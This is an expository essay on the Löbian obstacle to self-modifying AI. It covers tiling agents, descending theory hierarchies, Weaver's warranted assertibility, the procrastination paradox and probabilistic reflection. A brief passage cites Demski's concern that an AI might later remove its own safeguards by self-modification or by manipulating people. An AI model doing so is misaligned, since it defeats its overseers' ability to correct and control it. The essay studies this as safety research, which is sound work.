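*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) reduces the problem to two agents and one rule. Tiling agents approve the construction of agents much like themselves, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

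Call the parent A1 and the successor it might build A0. Both reason in the same theory T, which is at least as strong as PA, and both want to bring about a goal G. Each follows the rule that it takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. (The paper also accepts outcomes in which nothing important happens, so that a successor that never finds a proof counts as harmless. Here G covers those outcomes too.)

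Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 must first prove that it leads to G. It can begin by reading A0's code, which shows that A0's motors stay off until a checker has accepted a proof in T. Write Do(b) for "A0 takes action b". On the assumption that it builds A0, A1 can prove:

1. For every action b, if Do(b), then □(Do(b) → G).

What A1 needs to prove is:

2. For every action b, if Do(b), then G.

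The argument from line 1 to line 2 seems obvious. Suppose A0 takes some action b. By line 1, T proves that if A0 takes b, the goal is reached, so this conditional is true. Since A0 does take b, the goal is reached.

The third sentence of that argument moves from "T proves it" to "it is true". To make this move for every action, A1 needs:

3. For every action b, □(Do(b) → G) → (Do(b) → G).

Line 3 is the soundness schema for T, applied to sentences about what A0 does. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance of it only if T already proves Do(b) → G for that particular action. A1 can therefore prove that A0 will act only on proofs, but it cannot conclude by this route that A0 will act well, which is exactly the Löbian obstacle.

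For example, suppose the goal is to keep a dam from bursting, and closing every gate during a flood would burst it. A1 wants to be sure that A0 will never do this. A0 would close the gates only if it found a proof in T that closing them keeps the dam safe, so A1 has to show that T contains no such proof. But proving in T that even one sentence has no proof in T would prove T consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if T is consistent. So A1 can't rule out that T is inconsistent and that A0 will find a proof that closing the gates is safe.

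If A0 considers only proofs below a certain length, A1 could in principle check all of them, but it would then have done all of A0's thinking in advance.

In the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser 2013), Fallenstein explained why the result is awkward. The designers trust proofs in T, or they would have given the agent a different theory. It seems reasonable for the agent to trust these proofs too, and it has no special reason to doubt T, but it cannot derive from T the confidence that led its designers to choose T.

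### Why each successor needs a weaker theory

A1 can get past line 3 if A0 uses a different theory, one that A1's theory proves sound. The ladder of theories that begins with T₀ = PA provides examples, because each theory on it contains the soundness schema for the one below. But A1 reasons about all of A0's actions at once, so it needs a form of the schema with a variable: for every n, if the lower theory proves φ(n), then φ(n). We therefore assume that each step of the ladder adds this stronger form.

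An agent that reasons in T₃ can then build a successor that reasons in T₂. That successor can build one that reasons in T₁, which can build one that reasons in PA. The agent that reasons in PA can't approve a copy of itself. It could only build successors that reason in fragments of PA with weaker induction.

The successor's theory has to be weaker than the parent's. If the parent's theory P proves the soundness schema for the successor's theory S, then P proves everything that S proves, because for any proof in S, P can prove that the proof exists and derive its conclusion from soundness. P also proves that S is consistent, which S cannot prove.

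One reader of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft pointed out that a theory can prove another consistent without being stronger than it. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved PA consistent in a system that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. This doesn't help A1, because A1 needs its successor's theory to be sound, and by the argument above, only a stronger theory can prove that.

Starting at a higher stage does not remove the limit. An agent whose theory combines all the finite stages T₀, T₁, T₂, … can trust a successor at any finite stage. But it has to choose one, say stage one million, and only finitely many successors can follow from there. The same limit applies at higher infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

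*Goodstein sequences* illustrate what an agent loses when its successors must use weaker proof systems. To build one, you write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. You then change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1 to get the next term. You write that term in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. The terms keep growing for an extremely long time, but this sequence also reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

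Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove this, although PA can prove it separately for each starting number. T₁ proves the general statement, because PA can prove that it has a proof for every starting number, and the schema in T₁ allows the inference from this that every case is true.

Suppose a program accepts any number from a user and follows its Goodstein sequence down to 0. An agent that reasons in T₁ can give a single proof that the program always finishes. Its successor, which reasons in PA, needs a separate proof for each number.

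Few practical tasks depend on theorems like Goodstein's, and a designer could start the chain a billion steps up, so an agent might have many successors before it lost anything it needed. The stronger objection is that the limit has nothing to do with the agent's goal. Even if the goal calls for one more successor just as good as the last, the agent cannot approve it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the descent, but these have odd side effects.

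### Trusting an agent without predicting it

A1 would not need the soundness schema if it could work out in advance everything A0 would do. A1 could then prove separately that each of those actions leads to G. The machine that switches to pressing a lever can do this, because a short proof can cover everything its successor will do.

Requiring an agent to predict everything its successor will do would defeat the purpose of building a better one. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play just as well by making those moves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. They call this the *Vingean principle*, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what minds much cleverer than ours would do.

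The principle explains why lines 1 to 3 all begin with "for every action b". A1 may establish general facts about A0, such as that its motors need a valid proof before they move, but it may not assume it knows which proofs A0 will find. The more A0 is valuable for finding proofs that A1 could not, the more A1 has to rely on the general claim that what A0 proves is true.

### Demanding a proof with every change

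It may seem that a designer could avoid these difficulties by having the agent accept only changes that are proved safe. The agent would have to forgo some safe changes that have no such proof, but that seems a minor loss.

A1 already follows this proposed rule, and the trouble arises even with ordinary improvements. Suppose A1 wants to replace one of its sorting routines with a faster one that gives the same results. The new version would have the same theory, goal and rule for acting. But A1 still has to prove that the new version's actions will lead to G, and those actions will depend on the proofs the new version finds. The obvious argument therefore runs into the problem at line 3 again.

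The person who proposes the rule would naturally defend it by saying that a change with a proof of safety is in fact safe, which is the inference that A1 can't make. This inference matters even more for a long series of agents. The designer of the first agent can't examine the millionth, which may use principles that nobody yet understands. The designer has to argue that the millionth agent is safe because its predecessor builds only safe successors, and that the same was true of each earlier agent, back to the first. The first agent can't examine its distant descendants either, so it needs to be able to argue in the same way.

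The claim that the obstacle blocks even trivial changes depends on A1's rule being absolute. A1 must prove that an action reaches G, and proving that the action is no worse than the alternative isn't enough. Under the relaxed rule that Schmidhuber describes, that comparison is enough. An agent following it could justify replacing its sorting routine by proving that the old and new routines always lead to the same behaviour, without proving anything about whether that behaviour is good. The relaxed rule therefore allows changes that leave behaviour exactly as it was. Changes that alter which proofs the agent finds, or how soon it acts on them, are harder to justify, because the agent must compare the results of acting on different proofs.

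Comparative rules also have a difficulty. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent that switches to any program it judges better than its present one. It would accept a program that would save 1,000 people, let everyone else die and never improve again, as long as this was better than never switching. Schmidhuber would reply that the agent should compare the offer with waiting for a better program. But that requires the agent to judge how good its own later choices will be, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard Schmidhuber's rule as underspecified on this point.

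A more promising response is to build only successors whose behaviour is easy to analyse. For example, one can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every possible transition between them, and check by computer that none leads to disaster. Such a proof does not involve the soundness of T, because it is directly about what the successor can do. Software engineers already verify complicated systems this way.

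Fallenstein expects a self-improving AI to use proofs like these for many of its components. It might prove, for instance, that an image-processing routine always finishes within a certain number of steps. It is less clear how the method would apply to a successor whose job is to invent new designs, because the designer would have to list in advance what kinds of things the successor might invent.

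### Ten dollars to be destroyed

During the online discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a sceptic asked for a concrete self-modification in which Löb's theorem could cause an agent trouble. One participant gave the example of an agent that is offered $10 to let itself be destroyed. Another commenter quotes from this reply and attributes it to "Paul", apparently Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the paper at two workshops.

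Suppose the agent wants to raise money for a hospital and is good at it. It can easily prove that accepting the offer would raise $10. If it refuses, it will keep working and probably raise far more, but only because of what its future self decides to do. That future self will act on proofs in T, and the agent cannot prove in T that actions chosen this way are good. If the agent ranks its options by how much good it can prove each will do, it will take the $10.

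A Gödel machine would not necessarily make this mistake. It switches only if it can prove that switching is better, and it may be unable to prove either that its future is worth less than $10 or that it is worth more. In that case it stays as it is, but only because it lacks a proof, and it would turn down a very good offer for the same reason.

The agent in this example doesn't rewrite itself, but it still needs to trust a future self that has exactly the same code. One commenter therefore asked why the paper framed the problem as self-modification when it could equally well be framed as planning, which requires an agent to predict its own behaviour. The commenter added that, framed as planning, the problem seemed to be more about AI capability than safety, and that it might be unwise to invite more people to work on it in public.

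Another comment in the same discussion made the point in terms of learning. A sophisticated agent should be able to notice that new evidence will change its mind, and expect to make better decisions as a result. That expectation gives it a reason to look for evidence. A designer could instead build in the assumption that information is good, but then the agent would not know when the assumption was wrong. On this view, even ordinary planning requires self-trust, and replacing one's own code is a special case where that need is unusually easy to see.

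### What reflective reasoners would be expected to solve

The sceptic was not persuaded that any of this would matter in practice. The $10 case seemed to be a problem only for agents that use proofs, and evolution had produced humans, who make plans that rely on their future selves without Löb's theorem preventing them.

Christiano, if he was the author, gave a reply that does not depend on future agents being theorem-provers. A reflective reasoner, one that reasons about its own reasoning, should be able to see that its own operation will tend to lead to good outcomes. He thought that reasonably intelligent and sane behaviour more or less requires this. Yet the best formal accounts of reasoning, of which he considered mathematical logic the strongest, do not explain how it is possible, so they are missing something. If reflective reasoning is likely to be an important part of advanced AI,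 and formal theories help people understand what they are building, a formal theory of reflective reasoning is worth having.

In this argument, the fact that people manage without a formal theory of self-trust counts in favour of the research, because it gives the theory something to explain. Christiano compared the sceptic's objection to telling an early logician that there was no need to formalise mathematical reasoning, because evolution had already made humans who were good at it.

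The sceptic accepted part of this and restated the doubt more carefully, arguing that either the problem would never need solving, or the people building AI would solve it in their ordinary work, since a machine that could not trust its own future decisions would not work properly. Christiano agreed that understanding reasoning well was probably necessary for building powerful agents, in which case the research would matter less. But he worried that people might instead build powerful systems by trial and error, without good ways to understand them. He said that people who had never heard of proof or probability might still build neural networks by experiment, but knowing about both would help them reason about what the networks would do.

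The restated doubt implies that Christiano's argument is more about theories of agents than about agents themselves, which is a fair reading. The argument gives good reason to think that the theory of reflective reasoning is incomplete, but it does not show that an agent built without the theory would take the $10. Fallenstein answers that people rely on themselves only moderately well, and that an agent rewriting itself billions of times would need far more confidence in each step.

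### What the researchers did not claim

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented their agents as a simplified model. The paper's announcement called its content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The proofs use first-order logic, which suits the inside of a computer chip but describes most of the outside world poorly. In the discussion, Yudkowsky denied that the paper was meant to show that the obstacle would block AI, or that its formalism would be good for a real AI. He expected anyone able to build a safe self-modifying AI to have already got past the problem, perhaps as a side effect of other work.

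Yudkowsky defended the model by comparing it with computer chess. Someone who couldn't describe how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power would be confused about chess or about computation, and would have no hope of building a chess computer, even though that description is very far from a working machine. In the same way, he thought, anyone who could not solve the simple problems in the paper must be a long way from building a stable self-modifying AI. At least one commenter sympathetic to the work found this too strong. The comparison also assumes that solving the simple problem is a step towards solving the real one, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody could be certain of that.

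Fallenstein likewise told Muehlhauser that an agent that acts only on proofs is a "toy model". A practical AI would be uncertain about many things, so it would have to use probabilities. Fallenstein expected it to still use proofs for questions about its own code, such as how a program would behave on ideal hardware, and probabilities to allow for faults in the real machine. Fallenstein hoped that work on the toy model would lead to insights that would lead to further insights, but admitted that research with such distant benefits was risky.

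Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed MIRI's research, described MIRI as believing that robust reasoning would resemble logical reasoning closely enough that obstacles to proof would also be obstacles in practice. A response published with the review disputed this description, saying that the systems in question need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do.

Demski's later work moves away from proofs but keeps the central question. *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to work on the problem, describes a predecessor that decides whether to modify a successor, where the two are usually the same agent at different times. In *Understanding Trust* he asks which properties *tile*, meaning that agents with them do not prefer to remove them from themselves or their successors. He argues that giving an AI system good properties at the start is not enough, because it might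 later have a motive to remove its safeguards by changing itself or manipulating people. His agents choose by expected utility, weighing possible outcomes by their probabilities. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had extended their results to such agents only very crudely, and left open what rule such an agent should use to decide whether to modify itself.

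## The view that a different logic can supply self-trust

The Löbian obstacle arises when a parent and its successor reason in the same theory, trust takes the form of the soundness schema, and the agent's reasoning obeys D1 to D3. Logicians have tried changing each of these assumptions. Most wanted an agent that could approve an endless series of successors, none much weaker than itself.

### Two endless chains

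Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents contains two constructions of this kind. One, nicknamed the waterfall, is an infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. An agent that reasons in U₀ can approve a successor that reasons in U₁, which can approve one that reasons in U₂, and so on without end, whereas successors moving down the ladder of theories built up from PA can go no further than PA. Every theory in the waterfall contains PA, so no successor reasons in a theory weaker than PA.

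The definition is circular, since U₀ refers to U₁, which refers to U₂, and so on without end. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

There is also a danger of inconsistency. If PA could prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, an argument much like Löb's would show that U₀ is inconsistent. The construction avoids this by making the trust conditional. Let ψ(n) mean that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard theory of sets. Then Uₙ is PA together with the axioms

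ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ), for every φ,

where □ₙ₊₁ means "provable in Uₙ₊₁". If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, each by checking a single number, so each theory does get the schema for the next. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent.

The same condition yields a proof that U₀ is consistent if ZFC is. Working inside ZFC, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a proof of a contradiction. Then Uₙ is just PA, because the condition on its extra axioms is false. Uₙ₋₁ is PA plus the soundness schema for PA, and so on up to U₀, which is finitely many steps up the ordinary ladder. ZFC proves all of those theories consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, U₀ is consistent. If U₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, and would therefore prove that ZFC is consistent.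 By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

The other construction, Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, uses a single theory for every agent. In its simplest version, the theory V is PA with an extra constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and this axiom for every formula φ:

If κ > 0 and V proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

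V is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axioms are vacuously true. If every theorem of V is true when κ is n, then the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and so are the theorems.

Suppose the goal is to keep a dam standing, and each agent acts only if V proves that the dam will then stand for κ more steps. The parent knows that its successor will act only on such a proof, so it can infer from the axiom that the dam will stand for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. Building the successor takes one step, which brings the total to the κ steps that the parent's rule requires. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, in the same theory and with the same rule.

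Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered these constructions to show that endless chains are possible, and did not regard either as a natural design. In the waterfall, an agent's trust depends on whether a number encodes a contradiction in set theory, which has nothing to do with how well the successor reasons. With parametric polymorphism, the agent looks only κ steps ahead and can't prove that κ is more than, say, 100. If its goal were to finish a building within κ steps, it could not approve a plan that takes 101. The results also depend on the details of the formalisation. Fallenstein found that mathematical strength decreases in one version of parametric polymorphism, a result included in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

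In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related technique called model polymorphism in the theorem prover HOL4. They had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinite sets so big that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

### The procrastination paradox

The waterfall also has a more serious fault, which is easiest to see in an example. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

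The agent reasons, "If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have found a proof that it will get pressed even if I wait again. Whatever I prove is true, so the button will get pressed either way, and I may as well wait." It waits, but it finds the same argument at every later step, so the button never gets pressed.

Fallenstein and Soares make this precise with an agent that has a *fallback*, a default action it takes unless it finds one at least as good. An untrusted component, the *suggester*, may propose another action, together with a proof in a theory T that its expected utility is no lower than the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. In their example, the fallback is to press a button, which has utility 1, and the suggester proposes doing nothing, which has whatever utility the same agent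 achieves at the next step. If the agent presses the button at that step, the utility is 1. If it doesn't, it has a proof in T that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and if T proves its own soundness schema, the agent can conclude that waiting is also worth 1. T therefore proves that doing nothing now is no worse than pressing.

A theory that proves its own soundness schema is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so it is no surprise that an agent relying on one acts foolishly. The same argument also works for the waterfall, which is consistent. Suppose the agent at step n reasons in Uₙ and waits if Uₙ proves that some later agent will press the button. Uₙ proves that the next agent either presses the button or has a proof in Uₙ₊₁ that a later one will. Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is sound, so it proves that a later agent will press the button. This holds for every n, so every agent waits and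 none presses the button. Yudkowsky used a version of this argument against the waterfall. The theories all prove the false claim that someone will press the button later, but they never reach a contradiction, because no amount of waiting refutes that claim.

An agent that uses ZFC alone does better here. It can't prove that its future self's proofs are true, so the argument for waiting fails and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back. This seems to me

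the most useful thing in their paper, since

 it means that the obstacle sometimes protects the agent from a bad argument.

Fallenstein and Soares also apply their analysis to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. To justify a rewrite, the machine must prove that rewriting is strictly better than staying as it is. But it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and a machine with an inconsistent theory could "prove" anything, including that it should adopt the best possible policy. So it can't prove that staying as it is would be worse. This argument doesn't apply to the lever example, because pressing the lever is already the best policy and any delay reduces the reward.

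### Trust limited to certain goals

The simplest remedy that Fallenstein and Soares discuss is to start seven rungs up the ladder, which allows seven rewrites. A better one comes from Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, who changed the waterfall so that each theory proves only that the next is consistent:

Sₙ is PA together with the axiom ψ(n) → "Sₙ₊₁ is consistent".

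These theories are sound if ZFC is consistent. The consistency proof for the waterfall also applies to them, so every Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, which makes the one axiom that Sₙ adds to PA true.

Consistency is enough for some goals, for the same reason that anyone who accepts PA's consistency can trust a PA proof of Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose the goal is that the dam never bursts, in a world that a computer could simulate. A burst would happen at some particular time, so it would correspond to a counterexample to the conjecture. Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, so a parent that reasons in Sₙ can trust a proof in Sₙ₊₁ that an action keeps the dam safe forever. The parent can use this argument for every action its successor might take, and the chain of successors never has to end.

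The theories get weaker, since Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent and Sₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. But Fallenstein points out that their proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of a theory's strength, cannot decrease forever, so from some stage onwards the theories all have the same ordinal.

This works for goals that, if they fail, fail at a definite time. "The button gets pressed eventually" is not one of them. Fallenstein and Soares show that many reward-based goals can still be put in the required form. Suppose later rewards count for less, so that the total reward still available after time t shrinks towards zero as t grows. Then one action is at least as good as another if, for all times t and s, the reward the first has earned by t, plus the most it could still earn, is at least the reward the second has earned by s. If the rewards and discounts are computable, each of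 these comparisons is a finite calculation. Discounting also means that pressing the button later earns less reward.

This trust has a limit, which Łełyk and Walsh (2025) state in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong, *2-consistent* theories in which each theory proves the 2-consistency of the next. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency but much weaker than soundness. Łełyk and Walsh found that sequences too complicated for a program to list are sometimes possible, depending on how one encodes them in arithmetic. Such sequences are little help to an agent that is itself a program and has to work out which theory its successor will use.

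### A warrant instead of the truth

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed keeping the agent's theory unchanged and changing what counts as a good enough reason to act. In a 2014 MIRI interview, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, he describes someone who must prove that a spaceship won't blow up before she builds it. The proof is tedious, so she writes a program to fill in the details, and the program reports that it has succeeded. She now knows that a proof exists, but if she reasons in a fixed theory, she can't infer from this that the ship is safe. She has to check the whole proof line by line, although she already knows it is correct.

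One could tell her to treat "there is a proof that the ship is safe" as permission to build it. This helps, but not in every case. She might prove that the ship is safe if some unsettled conjecture is true, and that there is a proof that the ship is safe if the conjecture is false. She then knows that the ship is safe or provably safe, but she hasn't proved either one separately, so neither permission applies.

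General claims are also difficult, because she might show that for every n the theory proves φ(n) without being able to prove that φ(n) holds for every n. Nobody can design a consistent theory, at least as strong as PA, in which this step is always possible. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in this theory". The theory can prove that it proves φ(n) for every n. If n codes no such proof, a calculation confirms this, and if n does code one, the theory proves everything, including φ(n). If the theory could also prove that φ(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

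Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, deals with these cases by adding a predicate for *warranted assertibility*. Write W(φ) for "there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ". This does not mean that some fixed theory proves φ. The main axioms are:

- φ → W(φ), which Weaver calls *capture*.
- W(φ → χ) → (W(φ) → W(χ)).
- W("φ(n) for every n") holds exactly when W(φ(n)) holds for every n.

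Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, W(φ) → φ, which he calls *release*. Accepting release would mean accepting all justifications as sound at once, including any that relied on release itself. He also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain W, so one can't assume that a sentence is either assertible or not.

A sentence L that means "L is not assertible" shows why release must be dropped. If L is true, then by capture it is assertible. This contradicts L, so L is false. With release, W(L) would imply L, so L's being false would imply that L is not assertible. But that is what L means, so L would be both true and false. Without release, the argument shows only that L is false, which is not a contradiction.

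Weaver's theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible. One of its axioms states that its other axioms are assertible, and by capture, that axiom is assertible too. The rules of inference preserve assertibility, so every line of every proof is assertible. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the theory proves □φ → W(φ) but not □φ → φ.

Weaver then adds the *box rule* to the agent's design, under which W(φ) permits any action that φ would permit. The spaceship builder can now act on her program's report. If the ship is either safe or provably safe, it is assertibly safe, so she can build it. If φ(n) is provable for every n, each φ(n) is assertible, so the claim that φ(n) holds for every n is also assertible.

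Whether this counts as self-trust is debatable. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, his theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on to any finite depth. So a designer who believes the arithmetic has good reason to install the box rule. But Weaver notes that the axioms remain consistent if one interprets W as true of every sentence, even 0 = 1. The agent therefore can't prove that any sentence is not assertible, and "my theory is assertibly consistent" is much less informative than "my theory is consistent". The designer supplies the confidence that W(φ) is a good guide to action.

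### Why a successor that acts is harder

In Weaver's approach, an agent can rely on an assistant that only proves theorems. When the assistant reports a proof of φ, the agent infers W(φ) and applies the box rule. Weaver therefore suggests that a self-modifying machine could restrict which parts of its code it may rewrite, so that the new parts are used only for reasoning and not for carrying out actions.

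Before letting the successor act, the first agent has to endorse every decision the successor might make. Suppose the successor takes an action b only if it has proved Do(b) → G, where G is the goal. Then the first agent can show that if the successor takes b, this conditional is assertible. Do(b) is also assertible, by capture, so G is assertible. But the first agent can't conclude that G is true, so it can approve the successor only if its own standard is looser, accepting W(G) where the successor requires G.

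This leads to another countdown. An agent that accepts W⁹(G), meaning G with nine Ws in front, can approve a successor that requires W⁸(G), which can approve one that requires W⁷(G), and so on until the Ws run out. Weaver makes the chain endless by adding constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all of these axioms. But any proof uses only finitely many of them, and large enough numbers satisfy those, so the axioms never produce a contradiction. Agent i acts on proofs that its action leads to G with κᵢ Ws in front. All the agents reason in the same theory, and their standards are equivalent in practice because no κᵢ has a definite value.

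The chain seems vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. To approve its successor, an agent must show that the successor will take some action and will act only on a suitable proof. Building another successor is an action, so every agent could meet this standard by handing the task on. Weaver's result about false sentences covers any finite number of Ws, but κ₁ is larger than every ordinary number. He said in the interview that endless delegation was the reason to doubt that an agent should be allowed to hand its goals to a copy of itself. He also cited a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes precise his impression that only nonstandard solutions are possible.

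### Giving up knowledge of one's own knowledge

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) starts from the logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief. In these logics, Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". The paper traces Löb's theorem to four conditions. One is that the agent can consider self-referring sentences, and the other three are D1 to D3 restated for knowledge. D1 becomes *necessitation* (the agent knows whatever the logic proves), and D3 becomes *positive introspection* (Kφ → KKφ).

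The usual logics of knowledge meet all four conditions and also contain the Truth axiom, Kφ → φ. The agent knows this axiom by necessitation, so by Löb's theorem it knows every sentence, including false ones. The standard logic of belief fails too, because its agent believes itself consistent and so becomes inconsistent, like Smullyan's reasoner on the island.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. Both keep the Truth axiom, necessitation, consistent belief and the principle that the agent believes whatever it knows. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ, while in the weaker one, it does not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the more demanding condition that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, partly because that would bring back positive introspection.

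Giving up positive introspection prevents the derivation of Löb's theorem, but it isn't enough to make these logics safe. Let L now be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know L".

1. L ↔ ¬KL, by the choice of L.
2. KL → L, by the Truth axiom.
3. ¬KL, because by lines 1 and 2 KL would imply its own negation.
4. L, from lines 1 and 3.
5. KL, from line 4 by necessitation, which contradicts line 3.

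This argument, which philosophers call the paradox of the knower, never uses positive introspection. Weaver leaves out release, another name for the Truth axiom, for a similar reason. Ahrenbach's proofs of safety use small models in which positive introspection and Löb's theorem fail. These models show that Löb's theorem does not follow from his axioms, but they do not show that the axioms are consistent with self-referring sentences. He can't easily exclude L, since he uses a sentence of this form as his example and argues that a logic without such sentences is unsuitable for humanlike agents. To avoid the paradox, he would also have to restrict the Truth axiom or necessitation.

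This contradiction does not arise for belief alone, which has no Truth axiom, and that leaves open whether a capable reasoner could do without positive introspection (D3). People often do. Someone may know a telephone number without being sure that she knows it until she tries to dial it. But an agent that believes whatever follows from a fixed list of axioms at least as strong as PA cannot do without D3, because D3 is then a theorem about its beliefs. To lose D3, it would have to give up some arithmetic or the ability to describe how it forms beliefs. The second loss would be worse for a self-modifying agent, because its case for a new version of itself starts with an accurate description of how that version will reason.

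Logicians have built consistent theories that prove their own consistency but give up some arithmetic, such as the assumption that any two numbers have a product. An agent restricted to such a theory would struggle with much of the ordinary reasoning about programs that it needs to judge a successor.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

In all the endless chains, the parent's standard differs slightly from its successor's, so no agent endorses exactly the standard it uses. The waterfall and Fallenstein's sound sequence move to the next theory, parametric polymorphism replaces κ with κ − 1, and Weaver removes one W. Each construction is designed so that these small differences never run out. Ahrenbach's logics do not describe successors, so they leave open whether one agent could approve another.

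All the chains satisfy the prediction part of the Vingean principle, because the parent reasons about every possible action at once. The trust part is harder to satisfy. Agents in the waterfall trust their successors completely and are sometimes wrong to do so, and agents in Weaver's chain can apparently pass a task on forever. Fallenstein's sound sequence comes closest, because its agents have good reason to trust their successors, provided the goal is to prevent something or to earn discounted rewards of the right kind. This is an achievement, since many safety requirements have that form. But the sequence still gives an agent no reason to trust an exact copy of itself.

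In 2014, Weaver said that he preferred parametric polymorphism to his own approach, but that "something essential is missing from our current problem description". *Understanding Trust*, which drops the requirement of proof, credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show, however, that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

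## The view that probabilistic agents avoid the obstacle

An agent that acts only on proofs treats belief as all or nothing. Most reasoners are unsure about most things, so it matters whether the Löbian obstacle also applies to an agent that can be ninety per cent sure of something. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replaced proofs with probabilities in the proof of Löb's theorem and found a step that no longer works.

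### Where Löb's proof breaks

Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent assigns to φ, and suppose the agent can express statements about its own probabilities. The analogue of Löb's theorem would be that if the agent can prove "if P(φ) ≥ 0.8, then φ", it can prove φ. Copying the original proof requires a sentence L that is equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then φ".

If L is very probable, so is the conditional it is equivalent to. If the agent is also practically certain that P(L) ≥ 0.9, then φ is probable enough for the assumption to apply, and φ follows. In the original proof, D3 supplies this certainty, because whatever is provable is provably provable. A probabilistic agent can't know its own probabilities that exactly. If P(L) is exactly 0.9, the agent may be certain only that it is above 0.899. So the argument shows that φ follows if P(L) ≥ 0.901, while the condition in L is P(L) ≥ 0.9.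 The gap can be as small as we like, but any gap prevents the agent from moving from line 9 of Löb's proof to line 10, where it would conclude L.

The failure of one proof doesn't show that a theorem is false, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample. The agent can prove that the contradiction ⊥ is false. If it knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can also prove that P(⊥) is below 0.8. It can then prove "if P(⊥) ≥ 0.8, then ⊥", because the condition is false. If the analogue of Löb's theorem held, the agent could prove ⊥. The same argument fails for PA, which can't prove that ⊥ has no proof. The counterexample also addresses a commenter's suspicion that the small error in D3 was there only to block the theorem, because without the error the theorem would hold and the agent would be inconsistent.

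This removes an argument that self-trust is impossible, but it doesn't give the agent any self-trust. The counterexample is about a sentence the agent has already refuted, but to approve a successor, an agent has to expect it to be right about questions that are still open. Armstrong thought that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin, but he gives no rule for choosing actions and assumes that a suitable function P exists.

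### Probabilities that describe themselves almost exactly

The evidence that such a function exists came from a workshop shortly before. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and called it a "loophole" in a theorem of Alfred Tarski's. Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent theory of the usual kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano proposed that a theory might still be able to describe its own probabilities if the description was slightly imprecise.

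His *reflection principle* states that for all numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

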